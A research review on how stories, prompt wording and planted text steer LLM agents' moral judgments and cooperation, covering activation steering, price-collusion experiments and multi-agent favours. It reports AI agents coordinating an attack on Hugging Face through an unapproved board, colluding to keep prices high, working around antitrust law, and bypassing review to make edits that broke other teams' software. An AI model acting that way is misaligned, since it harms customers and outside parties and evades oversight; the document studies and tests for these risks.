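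No published experiment seems to have compared a story with an instruction that has the same content in a social dilemma. The nearest evidence is a May 2026 report from Anthropic that training its models on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems improved their behaviour, even in tests that looked nothing like the training texts. The result doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of text, and training changes the model itself, whereas a bedtime story only changes the prompt.

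A direct test could give some groups of agents the turnip tale, others its moral in a sentence ("everyone's contribution matters, however small") and others the rule to contribute 10 tokens. All the groups would need the same model and introductory wording, and some games should include a free-rider or a multiplier below 1, which makes contributing destroy tokens. The tale would have an advantage if agents given the tale contributed about as much as those given the rule when the multiplier was 1.5, but stopped contributing when it was below 1.

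## Harmful stories and what a story changes inside the model

The turnip tale and the other bedtime stories praise people who help one another. Agents may also read stories about betrayal, cheating or violence, by accident or because somebody planted them. Two studies from 2026 tested how accounts of bad and good conduct affect a single model's choices. Neither study had agents play with one another, so any conclusion about cooperation in groups is an inference. One of them and some related work also examined what changes inside a model, which helps in judging why stories have an effect.

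### Moral judgment after stories of crime and cruelty

For *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 300 negative narratives. A hundred were accounts of killings adapted from real criminal cases. The other 200 described everyday wrongs, with 50 each on privacy violations, deception, violence and the mistreatment of vulnerable people. Ten models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered moral questions with and without narratives in their context.

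The questions came from the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Each question describes two short situations in the first person and asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in the first, the second, both or neither. Guessing would score 25%.

Yu and colleagues report average drops in accuracy of 12% to 31%. After the killings, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B from 53% to 39%. These are drops of 11 and 14 percentage points, or 18% and 27% of the original scores, so the reported range is presumably relative. The range doesn't cover Nemotron-49B, a Llama model that NVIDIA modified, whose accuracy hardly changed.

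Everyday narratives also lowered accuracy in most models. Narratives about violence and privacy lowered it most on average, though the discussion of the results ranks the types without giving their averages. Most of the extra errors were on morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people.

Yu and colleagues compared the narratives with no narrative at all, so some of the drop could come from having any long, irrelevant text in the prompt. There is some evidence that content matters, because stories about the neglect of vulnerable people worsened answers about such people more than stories about killings did. They call the exposure prolonged, but don't report how long the narratives were or how many a model read before each question.

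Lower accuracy can also result from overly strict moral standards. Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 became too strict and condemned harmless behaviour, while the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more lenient and accepted acts they had previously judged wrong. (This classification includes two Qwen models that aren't among the ten the paper lists.) In a public goods game, an overly strict agent might punish partners who had done nothing wrong, and a lenient one might excuse its own free-riding.

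First-person narratives had a stronger effect than third-person versions of the same events, by up to 18%. Yu and colleagues think first-person stories draw the model into the narrator's point of view. But the exam questions are also in the first person, so a model that has just read a murderer's confession may confuse the murderer with the narrator of the question.

The researchers also compared the advice that models gave. Without narratives, a model told a bullied student to talk to someone they trusted. After stories of bullying and abandonment, it warned, "Most people only watch from a distance." These are selected examples rather than counts. Still, this change in advice may matter more for cooperation than the exam scores do, because a conditional cooperator that becomes pessimistic about others will give less.

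As remedies, Yu and colleagues suggest reminding models of their principles during long conversations, checking their written reasoning for cynicism, and limiting how much earlier text they keep. They report no tests of these ideas.

### One good or bad deed

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, used much shorter texts. The prompt tells the model that it is a person, such as Alex, and describes in one line something Alex did last week. Alex then faces an unrelated decision. In one example, a utility company has mistakenly credited Alex with €30, and Alex can return all, half or none of it.

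The researchers took 360 past acts from a collection of everyday behaviour that people had rated as good, neutral or bad. They grouped the acts into 120 sets, each with one good, one neutral and one bad act. They also created 120 decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and responsibility. They matched each set with three decisions, which made 360 pairs. Each pair has a good, a neutral and a bad version, so there are 1,080 test items. One neutral act is described only as "having an opinion".

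La Cava and Tagarelli recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, rather than collecting single answers. They also rotated the letters A, B and C among the options, in case a model tended to pick a particular letter. They tested eight small models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The "9B" in a model's name means it has about nine billion weights.

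The table shows how many percentage points each record added to the probability of the most moral option, measured on 120 pairs held out for testing. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Good record vs neutral | Bad record vs neutral | Good record vs bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 | +15.4* |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 | +5.3* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 | +5.2* |
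| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 | +5.1* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4* |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

A good record made the moral choice more likely in every model, though only by a few points in most. Bad records had smaller effects, none statistically clear on this measure. When the researchers listed three records together, the moral choice became steadily more likely in five models as the number of good records increased, while extra bad records usually changed little.

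Psychologists have found that a good deed can lead people either to keep behaving well or to feel entitled to some selfishness. On average, these models showed only the first pattern.

Differences between the two studies may explain why bad records had a weak effect while Yu and colleagues found large drops. One line about a misdeed is very different from a detailed account of a killing, and choosing an action is a different task from judging one. The studies also used mostly different models.

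### Finding a direction and steering with it

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word piece in the prompt. These numbers carry what the model has computed so far and feed into the next layer.

La Cava and Tagarelli recorded the activations of each model when it read good records and when it read neutral ones. They averaged each set over 180 pairs and subtracted one average from the other:

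direction = average activations with good records − average activations with neutral records

The result is another list of numbers. It is called a direction because each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference is then an arrow from the "neutral" point to the "good" one.

The researchers first tested the arrow on records that hadn't been used to build it. Activations lay further along the arrow for the good record than for the neutral one in 71% to 93% of test pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for OLMo 2 7B was 75%, even though good records had no clear effect on that model's choices. A model can evidently carry information about a past deed without using it much in its decision.

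The next step was activation steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running. The researchers kept the neutral record and left the prompt exactly as it was. At one layer, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations of every word piece in the prompt, or subtracted it:

steered activations = original activations ± strength × direction

They set the strength so that the change was about 10% of the activations' typical size. In one decision, Casey can hold a friend's place in a queue. Gemma 2 2B assigned these probabilities:

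| | Help for 30 minutes | Help for 15 minutes | Don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted | 0.9% | 15.4% | 83.7% |
| No steering | 30.3% | 64.7% | 5.0% |
| Direction added | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The average effects were smaller than in this example. Adding the direction raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17 percentage points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered it by up to 16 (in Gemma 2 9B). Fourteen of the 16 changes, two for each model, were statistically clear. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than putting a good deed in the prompt. Scores on six general ability tests fell by 0.9% on average, about as much as with random directions.

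These results show that the direction can change a choice, but not that a good record normally affects choices through it. A direction that made the model favour whichever option sounds most respectable would produce the same results, even if it had nothing to do with Alex's past.

La Cava and Tagarelli addressed part of this problem by building a second direction from pleasant events that had no moral content. The moral direction had a larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. However, they had chosen each model's layer partly because the moral direction beat the pleasant one there. The final comparison used new pairs, but the choice of layer still favoured the moral direction.

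They also applied the moral direction to 200 decisions from another collection of stories. In five models, adding it made the moral choice more likely and subtracting it made that choice less likely. In OLMo 2 1B, both effects were small and reversed.

### Associations with words and settings

The simplest explanation of story effects is that words about kindness make kind answers more probable. The bedtime experiment couldn't show whether this is correct, because its most cooperative stories also contained many cooperative words.

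*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that the names of the moves in a prisoner's dilemma affect how often models cooperate. In a 50-round game, Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. When they renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

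They then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a logit lens, which shows the answer a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. The model leaned towards defecting for about three-quarters of the layers. Near the end, the probability of cooperating jumped to 95%, but the last layer brought it down to 39%. With "Circle" and "Square", the late jump disappeared.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a direction that controlled the choice. By setting its value at a single layer, they could move the probability of cooperating from 0% to 93%. But the direction doesn't seem to represent cooperativeness in general, because in the stag hunt it pushed the model towards "Hare", the safe choice for a player who doesn't trust the other. The finding is also somewhat fragile. When they repeated the procedure on new examples, they got an almost unrelated direction that had little control over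 the choice when they set its value the same way.

Their figures also conflict with their conclusion that the last layer's answer matches how three models play when they reason first. Llama 3 70B had the most cooperative answer at that layer, 82%, but it defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were the names of the moves, so they may have a much stronger effect there than in a fable. Associations can also attach to a whole setting. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same structure, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game, agents could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around.

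Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion game. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the personality the prompt assigned. In the disease and mansion games, agents that took more of the favoured action tended to do worse in two of the three models, so this doesn't look like useful adaptation.

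The preferences didn't weaken when Wang and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_BETA", so the original names can't explain the story's effect. In the disease game, the share of actions spent talking rose from 31% to 52%, though this test had only seven sessions per game.

The wording of the assigned personalities, however, mattered a great deal. One description of a sociable learner produced similar behaviour across games only when it contained words such as "conversation" and "discussion". Rewriting it in abstract language with the same meaning removed 95% of that consistency. If stories work the same way, a fable whose characters "give" and "share" might affect contributions more than one that expresses the same moral in abstract language.

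### Playing a character

A model might instead treat the story as information about who is speaking and choose what that person would choose. The bedtime wrapper encourages this by giving the agent a mother and a childhood.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested part of this idea by attributing the good deed to somebody else. The effect became clearly smaller in four of the eight models. Gemma 2 9B shows the pattern best. Its odds of making the moral choice (the probability of that choice divided by the probability of the other two) rose by these factors compared with a neutral record:

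| What the record describes | Odds of the moral choice |
|---|---|
| A good deed by the person the model plays | × 2.8 |
| A good deed by somebody else | × 1.8 |
| A pleasant event with no moral content | × 1.5 |

If word association were the only process, the first two rows would show about the same effect, since only the name differs. Playing a character explains the gap between them, but not why another person's good deed, or merely a pleasant event, makes Alex more honest. Both processes may therefore be at work in this model.

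*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It reports that GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick shifted blame onto the other party when prompted to answer as one side of a moral dilemma. However, that prompt assigned the role explicitly, while a story only offers characters that a model might imitate.

Shalizi and Farrell take this view much further in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), an essay that first appeared in the *Economist*. They compare AI to the oral poets who recombined stock heroes, fights and scenes in every performance, and argue that agents are "animated storybooks of structured human cultural knowledge". In their account, an agent decides what to do partly by telling itself a story about what a helpful assistant would do, and it can veer into a different role because its training data contains every kind of story. In *Agentic AI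 is myth set in motion* (2026), Farrell describes AI as "a kind of condensate of human culture".

On this account, a fable about a turnip would make an agent act as if it were in a tale where everyone works together. The idea fits the evidence on characters and could also apply to the settings that Wang and colleagues tested, since investigators in murder mysteries look for forensic clues. But the idea is weak because it can explain almost any result. Whether a model becomes lenient or strict after reading about murders, its training data surely contains a character who reacted that way.

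In one of the essay's examples, OpenAI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had apparently paused, but it rejoined the attack after another agent sent it the message "GO". Shalizi and Farrell see this as a switch to another narrative, but the agent may simply have followed an order.

### Guessing what the prompt's author wants

A model could also treat a story as a hint. A good deed placed directly before a moral choice may suggest that the prompt's writer wants to see consistent behaviour. Zhou and colleagues found that models could often infer a simulation's purpose from its instructions, and the prompts in *Echoes of Deeds* look a lot like a psychology experiment, with headings for the prior record and the current decision.

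This explanation predicts some of the same results as the idea that the model is playing a character. Something Alex did is a stronger hint about how Alex should act than something a stranger did, so the gap in Gemma's odds fits both explanations. This one might also explain why some models became too strict after reading about crimes, if they took the stories as a sign that someone was testing their safety.

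Steering changed the model's choices without any change to the wording, so choices can shift without a hint in the prompt. When the wording does change, it may still act as a hint. The researchers could have tested for this by telling the model that the record was there because of a software error. If the record affected choices only by hinting at what the prompt's author wanted, it should then have no effect.

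### A general moral representation

The most far-reaching explanation is that models have an internal representation of something like altruism, which many different texts can strengthen or weaken. If so, the fable of the sticks and a record of returning a lost wallet would both influence choices by changing that representation.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Sun and Zhang built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from its answers to 50 everyday dilemmas about subjects such as charity and helping co-workers, then used it to steer the model in economic games. When the model had $100 and could give any amount to a passive partner, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the direction added. The direction came from everyday dilemmas but changed decisions in games, as a general representation would.

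They also showed that ordinary text prompts encouraging altruism moved the model's activations along this direction. This doesn't prove that the prompts changed the model's choices through that shift.

Selfishness doesn't seem to be simply the opposite of altruism in this model. Prompts that encouraged self-interest barely changed its activations. Subtracting the direction had little effect at moderate strength and made the model give more at higher strength. This resembles the weak effect of bad records in La Cava and Tagarelli's experiment, although subtracting the direction in that experiment did work.

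Before any steering, however, there is little evidence of a specifically moral effect. Good deeds had a clearly larger effect than pleasant events in only two of La Cava and Tagarelli's eight models, and in one of these, OLMo 2 1B, both effects were tiny. The direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found is also hard to interpret as moral.

The evidence is therefore strongest for associations with words and settings, and there is some evidence that it also matters whose deed the text describes. Models seem to have internal directions related to good conduct, but none of these experiments shows that stories work through them. Researchers could test this by having a model read the fable of the sticks and then removing the altruism direction from its activations. If the fable still raised contributions, it would have to work in some other way.

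### From one model to a group

Sun and Zhang also found a direction for what the model expects from others, partly separate from the altruism direction. Adding it changed the model's predictions about a partner's generosity more than adding the altruism direction did. A dark story could therefore lower contributions by making an agent less willing to give or by making it expect less from its partners. Reassuring the agent about its partners might help only in the second case.

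A small change in how often each agent makes the generous choice can produce a larger change in how often the whole group does. If four agents each make that choice 70% of the time, independently, all four do so in 24% of rounds. At 80%, all four do so in 41%. The ten-point increase in each agent's rate is about as large as the effect of a good record on Gemma 2 9B.

Real groups are less predictable, because agents react to one another. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired Llama 3 8B, which usually defected, with any of three larger models, cooperation collapsed, although the larger models had cooperated with one another in every round. A harmful story that made one agent defect might have the same effect on its partners. But the agents in those pairs differed in model rather than in what they had read, and none of the twelve bedtime texts was about betrayal. In each of the 1,080 items of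 *Echoes of Deeds*, the model makes one choice and nobody responds to it.

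## Manipulation, and cooperation that harms people outside the group

If a story can change how much an agent gives, whoever writes the story gains some influence over money, time or access that belongs to somebody else. The agent's operator may not notice this influence, the person the agent represents may lose out, and a group that cooperates better may do more harm to people outside it. Researchers have measured harm to outsiders directly, but some of the evidence about hidden steering and unwanted generosity comes from experiments with prices and shopping rather than stories.

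### Steering that an operator would miss

The purpose of a fable about a turnip is much less obvious to an operator than that of a prompt line like "contribute everything", and even ordinary business language can steer an agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They made the user's long-run profit the top priority in every prompt. In one version, they then repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while in the other they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

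No prompt mentioned collusion, and the agents could not exchange messages. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but the profit reminder led to much higher prices, some above what a monopolist would charge.

A shop owner could easily pick the reminder without wanting to overcharge anyone. Asking the model whether it would lead a user into collusion wouldn't help much, because GPT-4 said it would not.

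Knowing the economic theory isn't enough to stop agents from keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues edited the undercutting prompt to add that early profit is better than late profit. A seller who cares less about the future has less reason to fear retaliation, so economists would expect lower prices. The average price stayed at about 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The agents' written plans also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

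Operators also can't rely on more reasoning to protect a model from manipulation. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, agents on a high reasoning setting followed defaults less but became more susceptible to social influence. A story about loyal companions may be more like social influence than a default, though the experiment did not test stories.

### Who places the text and what they should disclose

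| Who places the text | Where it could go | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data or built-in instructions | Published behaviour tests for each version of the model |
| Operator | The agent's standing prompt | A plain statement to users of how the text changes the agent's choices |
| User | A request or an attached document | A notice to others who share the agent |
| Another agent or a website | Messages, shared notes or product pages | A log of where each passage came from |

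Not everyone who places such text is an attacker. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes hostile outsiders from advertisers, platforms and tool providers, who can shape an agent through default settings or commercial incentives. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) studies changes that influence AI agents without making a page materially worse for people, so a person who checks the page may see nothing wrong. It reports signs of such changes in Etsy listings after ChatGPT's release. The evidence is observational, so sellers may have rewritten them for other reasons.

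Agents also leave text for one another. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and keep memory files. They write handoff notes, essays and poems for later versions of themselves. After several rounds of summarising, often only a conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given. A story could lose its label as a story in the same way, and later agents could mistake it for a fact about how the group behaves. The agents rarely go back to the records they write, which limits this danger.

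A careful lawyer would probably have approved both pricing prompts, so a useful disclosure would include test results, such as how much a prompt raised prices, as well as the prompt itself.

Telling everyone can also cause problems, because a rival that learns an agent is primed to give can exploit it. Fish and colleagues also quote a law firm's warning that regulators could treat public information about a pricing algorithm as communication with competitors. It seems better to give the full text and test results to the person represented and to an auditor.

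Regulators may want them too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) concludes from the pricing results that oversight may have to cover instructions and written reasoning as well as outcomes and code. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can currently monitor and verify firms' prompts. A rule might still work if it only required firms to keep every version of a prompt and hand those versions over if their prices look suspicious.

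### Generosity at somebody else's expense

The tokens in the bedtime-story games belonged to nobody, but an agent that negotiates a contract or shares out computing time spends something its user cares about. In mixed groups, the agents with the most cooperative stories earned the least. Similarly, when one seller had the profit reminder and the other had the prompt about undercutting, the seller with the profit reminder charged more and earned less.

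Shopping agents face a similar risk. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) altered web pages before agents saw them, and the changes influenced the agents significantly more than they influenced people.

A user who accepts an agent with its default settings has not agreed to the story's influence on it. To give meaningful consent, the user would need to know how the story changes the agent's behavior, roughly how much the agent would lose against an uncooperative partner, and how to remove the story. Some users would have good reason to agree. For example, the members of a farming cooperative could all give their agents the same story, since each would earn more if everyone did. But their consent would depend on the others keeping to the arrangement, so the agents would also need a way to stop giving to partners that break it.

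An agent can sometimes hold back from pursuing its owner's interests without the owner's consent. A client can't order a lawyer to lie in court, even if lying would win the case, because other people have a claim to honest treatment. Similarly, an agent doesn't wrong its owner by refusing to fix prices. But a free-rider in a public goods game has no comparable claim on the contributors' tokens, so a story that keeps an agent giving to a free-rider is much harder to justify without the owner's agreement.

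Other agents can also persuade an agent to abandon its own task. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes an agent that questioned whether to sacrifice its remaining running time for the group. After repeated encouragement from others, it carried out an experiment that would effectively end its run. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University suggests three possible causes: training to be agreeable, the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards a team's success. If the examples in human writing are a cause, stories affect agents in this way even before anyone adds one to a prompt.

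### Favours that broke other teams' software

The public goods game has no outsiders, so more cooperation always looks better. Suppose that each contributed token also costs people outside the group c tokens. With a multiplier of 1.5, the net effect of a contribution is

1.5 − 1 − c = 0.5 − c

If c is above 0.5, cooperation does more harm than good. Four agents that contribute all 200 of their tokens gain 100 in total, but at c = 0.8 the outsiders lose 160. The agents' collaboration score would still be 1, the maximum.

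Real agents have already cooperated against an outsider. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through an unapproved shared message board.

Harm can also come from ordinary helpfulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in the same collection of software. One agent, the requester, needed changes to files that belonged to the other, the owner. The researchers prompted the agents to send such requests to a reviewer, who answered during two warm-up tasks and was unavailable for the next ten. The owner could still edit its own files. It earned nothing by helping and never needed anything from the requester, so it could not expect a favour in return.

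Five of the ten tasks were traps, in which the obvious edit would break software belonging to an absent team. For example, an owner could raise a size limit for every service when only the requester needed a higher one. Every trap had a safe alternative, such as setting a separate limit for the requester.

The researchers ran 50 sequences of tasks for each model with each type of warm-up. One type had only harmless requests, while the other included harmful requests that the reviewer rejected.

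| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless warm-up | Harmful share of trap favours, harmless warm-up | Tasks with a favour, warm-up with rejections | Harmful share of trap favours, warm-up with rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 60% | 70% | 42% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 75% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 29% | 1% |

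Three of the four models often caused harm, though less after they had seen the reviewer turn down bad requests. They probably didn't detect the damage, because the tests they could run still passed after a harmful edit. This suggests carelessness rather than malice, and Claude's results show that a model could be more careful.

Choudhury and colleagues say that the favours bypass the intended workflow. However, the instructions did not explicitly forbid an owner from editing its own file to help someone, and agents obeyed once this rule was added. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-6 Luna, telling agents to edit only what their own task required cut favours from 86% of tasks to none. The requesters then could not complete any of their tasks.

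A rule that requests go only to the reviewer worked less well. Owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered, so favours continued in 61% of tasks, and about 44% of the favours on trap tasks still did harm.

Two remedies kept the benefits of cooperation. When the reviewer stayed available throughout, favours disappeared and the requesters' success rate rose from 54% to 93%. When the reviewer was unavailable but agents received feedback showing which edit had broken the software, the harmful share fell from 44% to 21%, while favours became more common.

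A text that encourages helping can also increase the behaviour that caused harm elsewhere in the study. Owners that had only four turns to finish a task did no favours, but after the researchers told them to help the requester when possible, they did favours in 87% of tasks. Choudhury and colleagues don't report the harmful share for those runs, and they didn't test a fable.

### Sellers that keep prices high

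Competing sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, which harms customers, who are outside the group. A seller that undercuts the others is the free-rider, and customers benefit from its lower prices.

The pricing result also held for a newer model. Two agents based on GPT-5.2, both with the profit reminder, charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues also tested bidders in an auction. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often, and the difference came out of the auctioneer's revenue.

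Similarity between agents seems to help sellers keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues used a DeepSeek reasoning model and varied how far ahead each seller's prompt told it to look, what data it saw and how many sellers competed.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
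| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

A shared story might therefore be most dangerous where agents already have the same goals and information. But diversity among agents doesn't guarantee safety. A smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and sellers with different prompts still charged more than the competitive price in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

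A firm could also end up with a collusive prompt that no employee wrote. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically rewritten prompts made high prices more stable, and that the effect carried over to markets with different demand.

But high prices do not prove collusion. Economists usually call it collusion only if sellers punish anyone who undercuts them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Some of the others charged high prices because they followed fixed rules or reacted to the size of the currency unit.

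Keppo and colleagues think that outcomes are what matter, since high prices hurt customers whatever causes them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Restricting sellers' access to one another's prices might break up an enforced cartel, but it would not help if prices were high because a model was confused by the currency.

A plain instruction not to collude can push prices lower than it needs to. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 mini sellers to avoid collusion, their price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. At the new price of about $1.04, each sale earned 4 cents over the $1 cost, compared with 47 cents at the competitive price. The owners' duty not to collude did not require them to sell almost at cost. In the market-division experiment described earlier, a written ban had hardly any effect, so it is hard to predict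 what such an instruction will do without testing it.

Models may also recognise a law and still work around it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which sellers could exchange messages. Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, then later proposed price floors. It also broke 11 truces across all the runs, so it didn't cooperate reliably with other sellers.

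### Whether a story is a nudge

Großmann and colleagues say they want to find out how to nudge agents towards cooperation. A fable is a nudge in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's original sense, because it leaves every option open.

The usual justification for nudging people applies less well to agents. A good nudge is supposed to benefit the person who chooses, for example by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. An agent in a public goods game has no use for the tokens it earns, so any benefit goes to the people behind it.

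Whether those people benefit depends on who sets the nudge. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* had players choose between baskets of prizes, with one suggested as the default. The default raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. Four models had exactly the same average with the default, which suggests that they accepted it every time. They did well because the researchers had picked a good basket, but a seller could use the same method to get rid of a bad one.

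An operator who puts a story in its own agent's prompt is more accurately said to be configuring the agent than manipulating it. "Manipulation" fits better when an outsider plants a story to change what somebody else's agent does. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives an example in which the target is a person: an agent may tell someone to stand up for their own benefit, because their vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer wants them to comply.

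The story might also wrong the agent itself. A person would have reason to complain if someone invented a mother and a childhood for them to influence their decisions. A model could have such a complaint only if it has interests of its own, and none of these experiments tests whether it does. The objections about hidden steering, consent and outsiders don't depend on this.

### Replies to these objections

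Every prompt frames a choice somehow, so an operator can't avoid influencing an agent by leaving the story out. Llama agents with no story still gave away about half their tokens, and neither of the pricing prompts was neutral. But this defense only excuses effects the operator couldn't have known about. A shop owner who has seen the test results and keeps the profit reminder has decided to charge more. The defense also doesn't excuse an outsider who plants text in secret.

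A better defence is that operators can publish a story and test it, which is harder with a tendency that a model acquired in training. Testing matters more than publication here, because readers are poor judges of what a text will do. But a test result may not carry over to another setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the fewest favours in the main test by Choudhury and colleagues (29% of tasks) but the most in a second test with real open-source software (89%).

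### Checks before use

The experiments support several checks on a story before anyone gives it to agents that act for real people:

- Retell the task in cooperative, competitive and plain settings, with the same payoffs and the same stated goal. A robustness score can summarise the results, but only alongside a test of whether the agent still responds to payoffs.
- Compare the story with no text, with an unrelated text in the same wrapper, and with a one-sentence instruction. If the instruction works as well, use it, because users can understand it more easily.
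- Add one free-rider and then two, and record what each agent earns in every round. The average for the group can hide a loss to the person one agent represents.
- Mix stories and models, since the operator won't control what other people's agents have read. Include some hostile text, such as the accounts of crime that lowered models' scores on moral questions.
- Make cooperation wasteful in some games, for example with a multiplier below 1, and see whether the agents stop.
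- Include people or teams who can't speak or act in the game, and measure what they lose. Choudhury and colleagues undid each favour to see whether the absent team's software recovered, which showed that the favour had caused the failure.
- Make the approval route unavailable for part of the test, because agents that follow the rules when a reviewer answers may behave differently when nobody does.
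- In markets, compare prices with the competitive level, then force one seller to cut its price and change the currency unit.
- Repeat the tests whenever the model or the wording changes.

Detecting rare harms requires large tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no harmful favours after the harmless warm-up, but the 95% interval for its rate of harmful favours reached 5%. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 favours on similar trap tasks would break another team's software.
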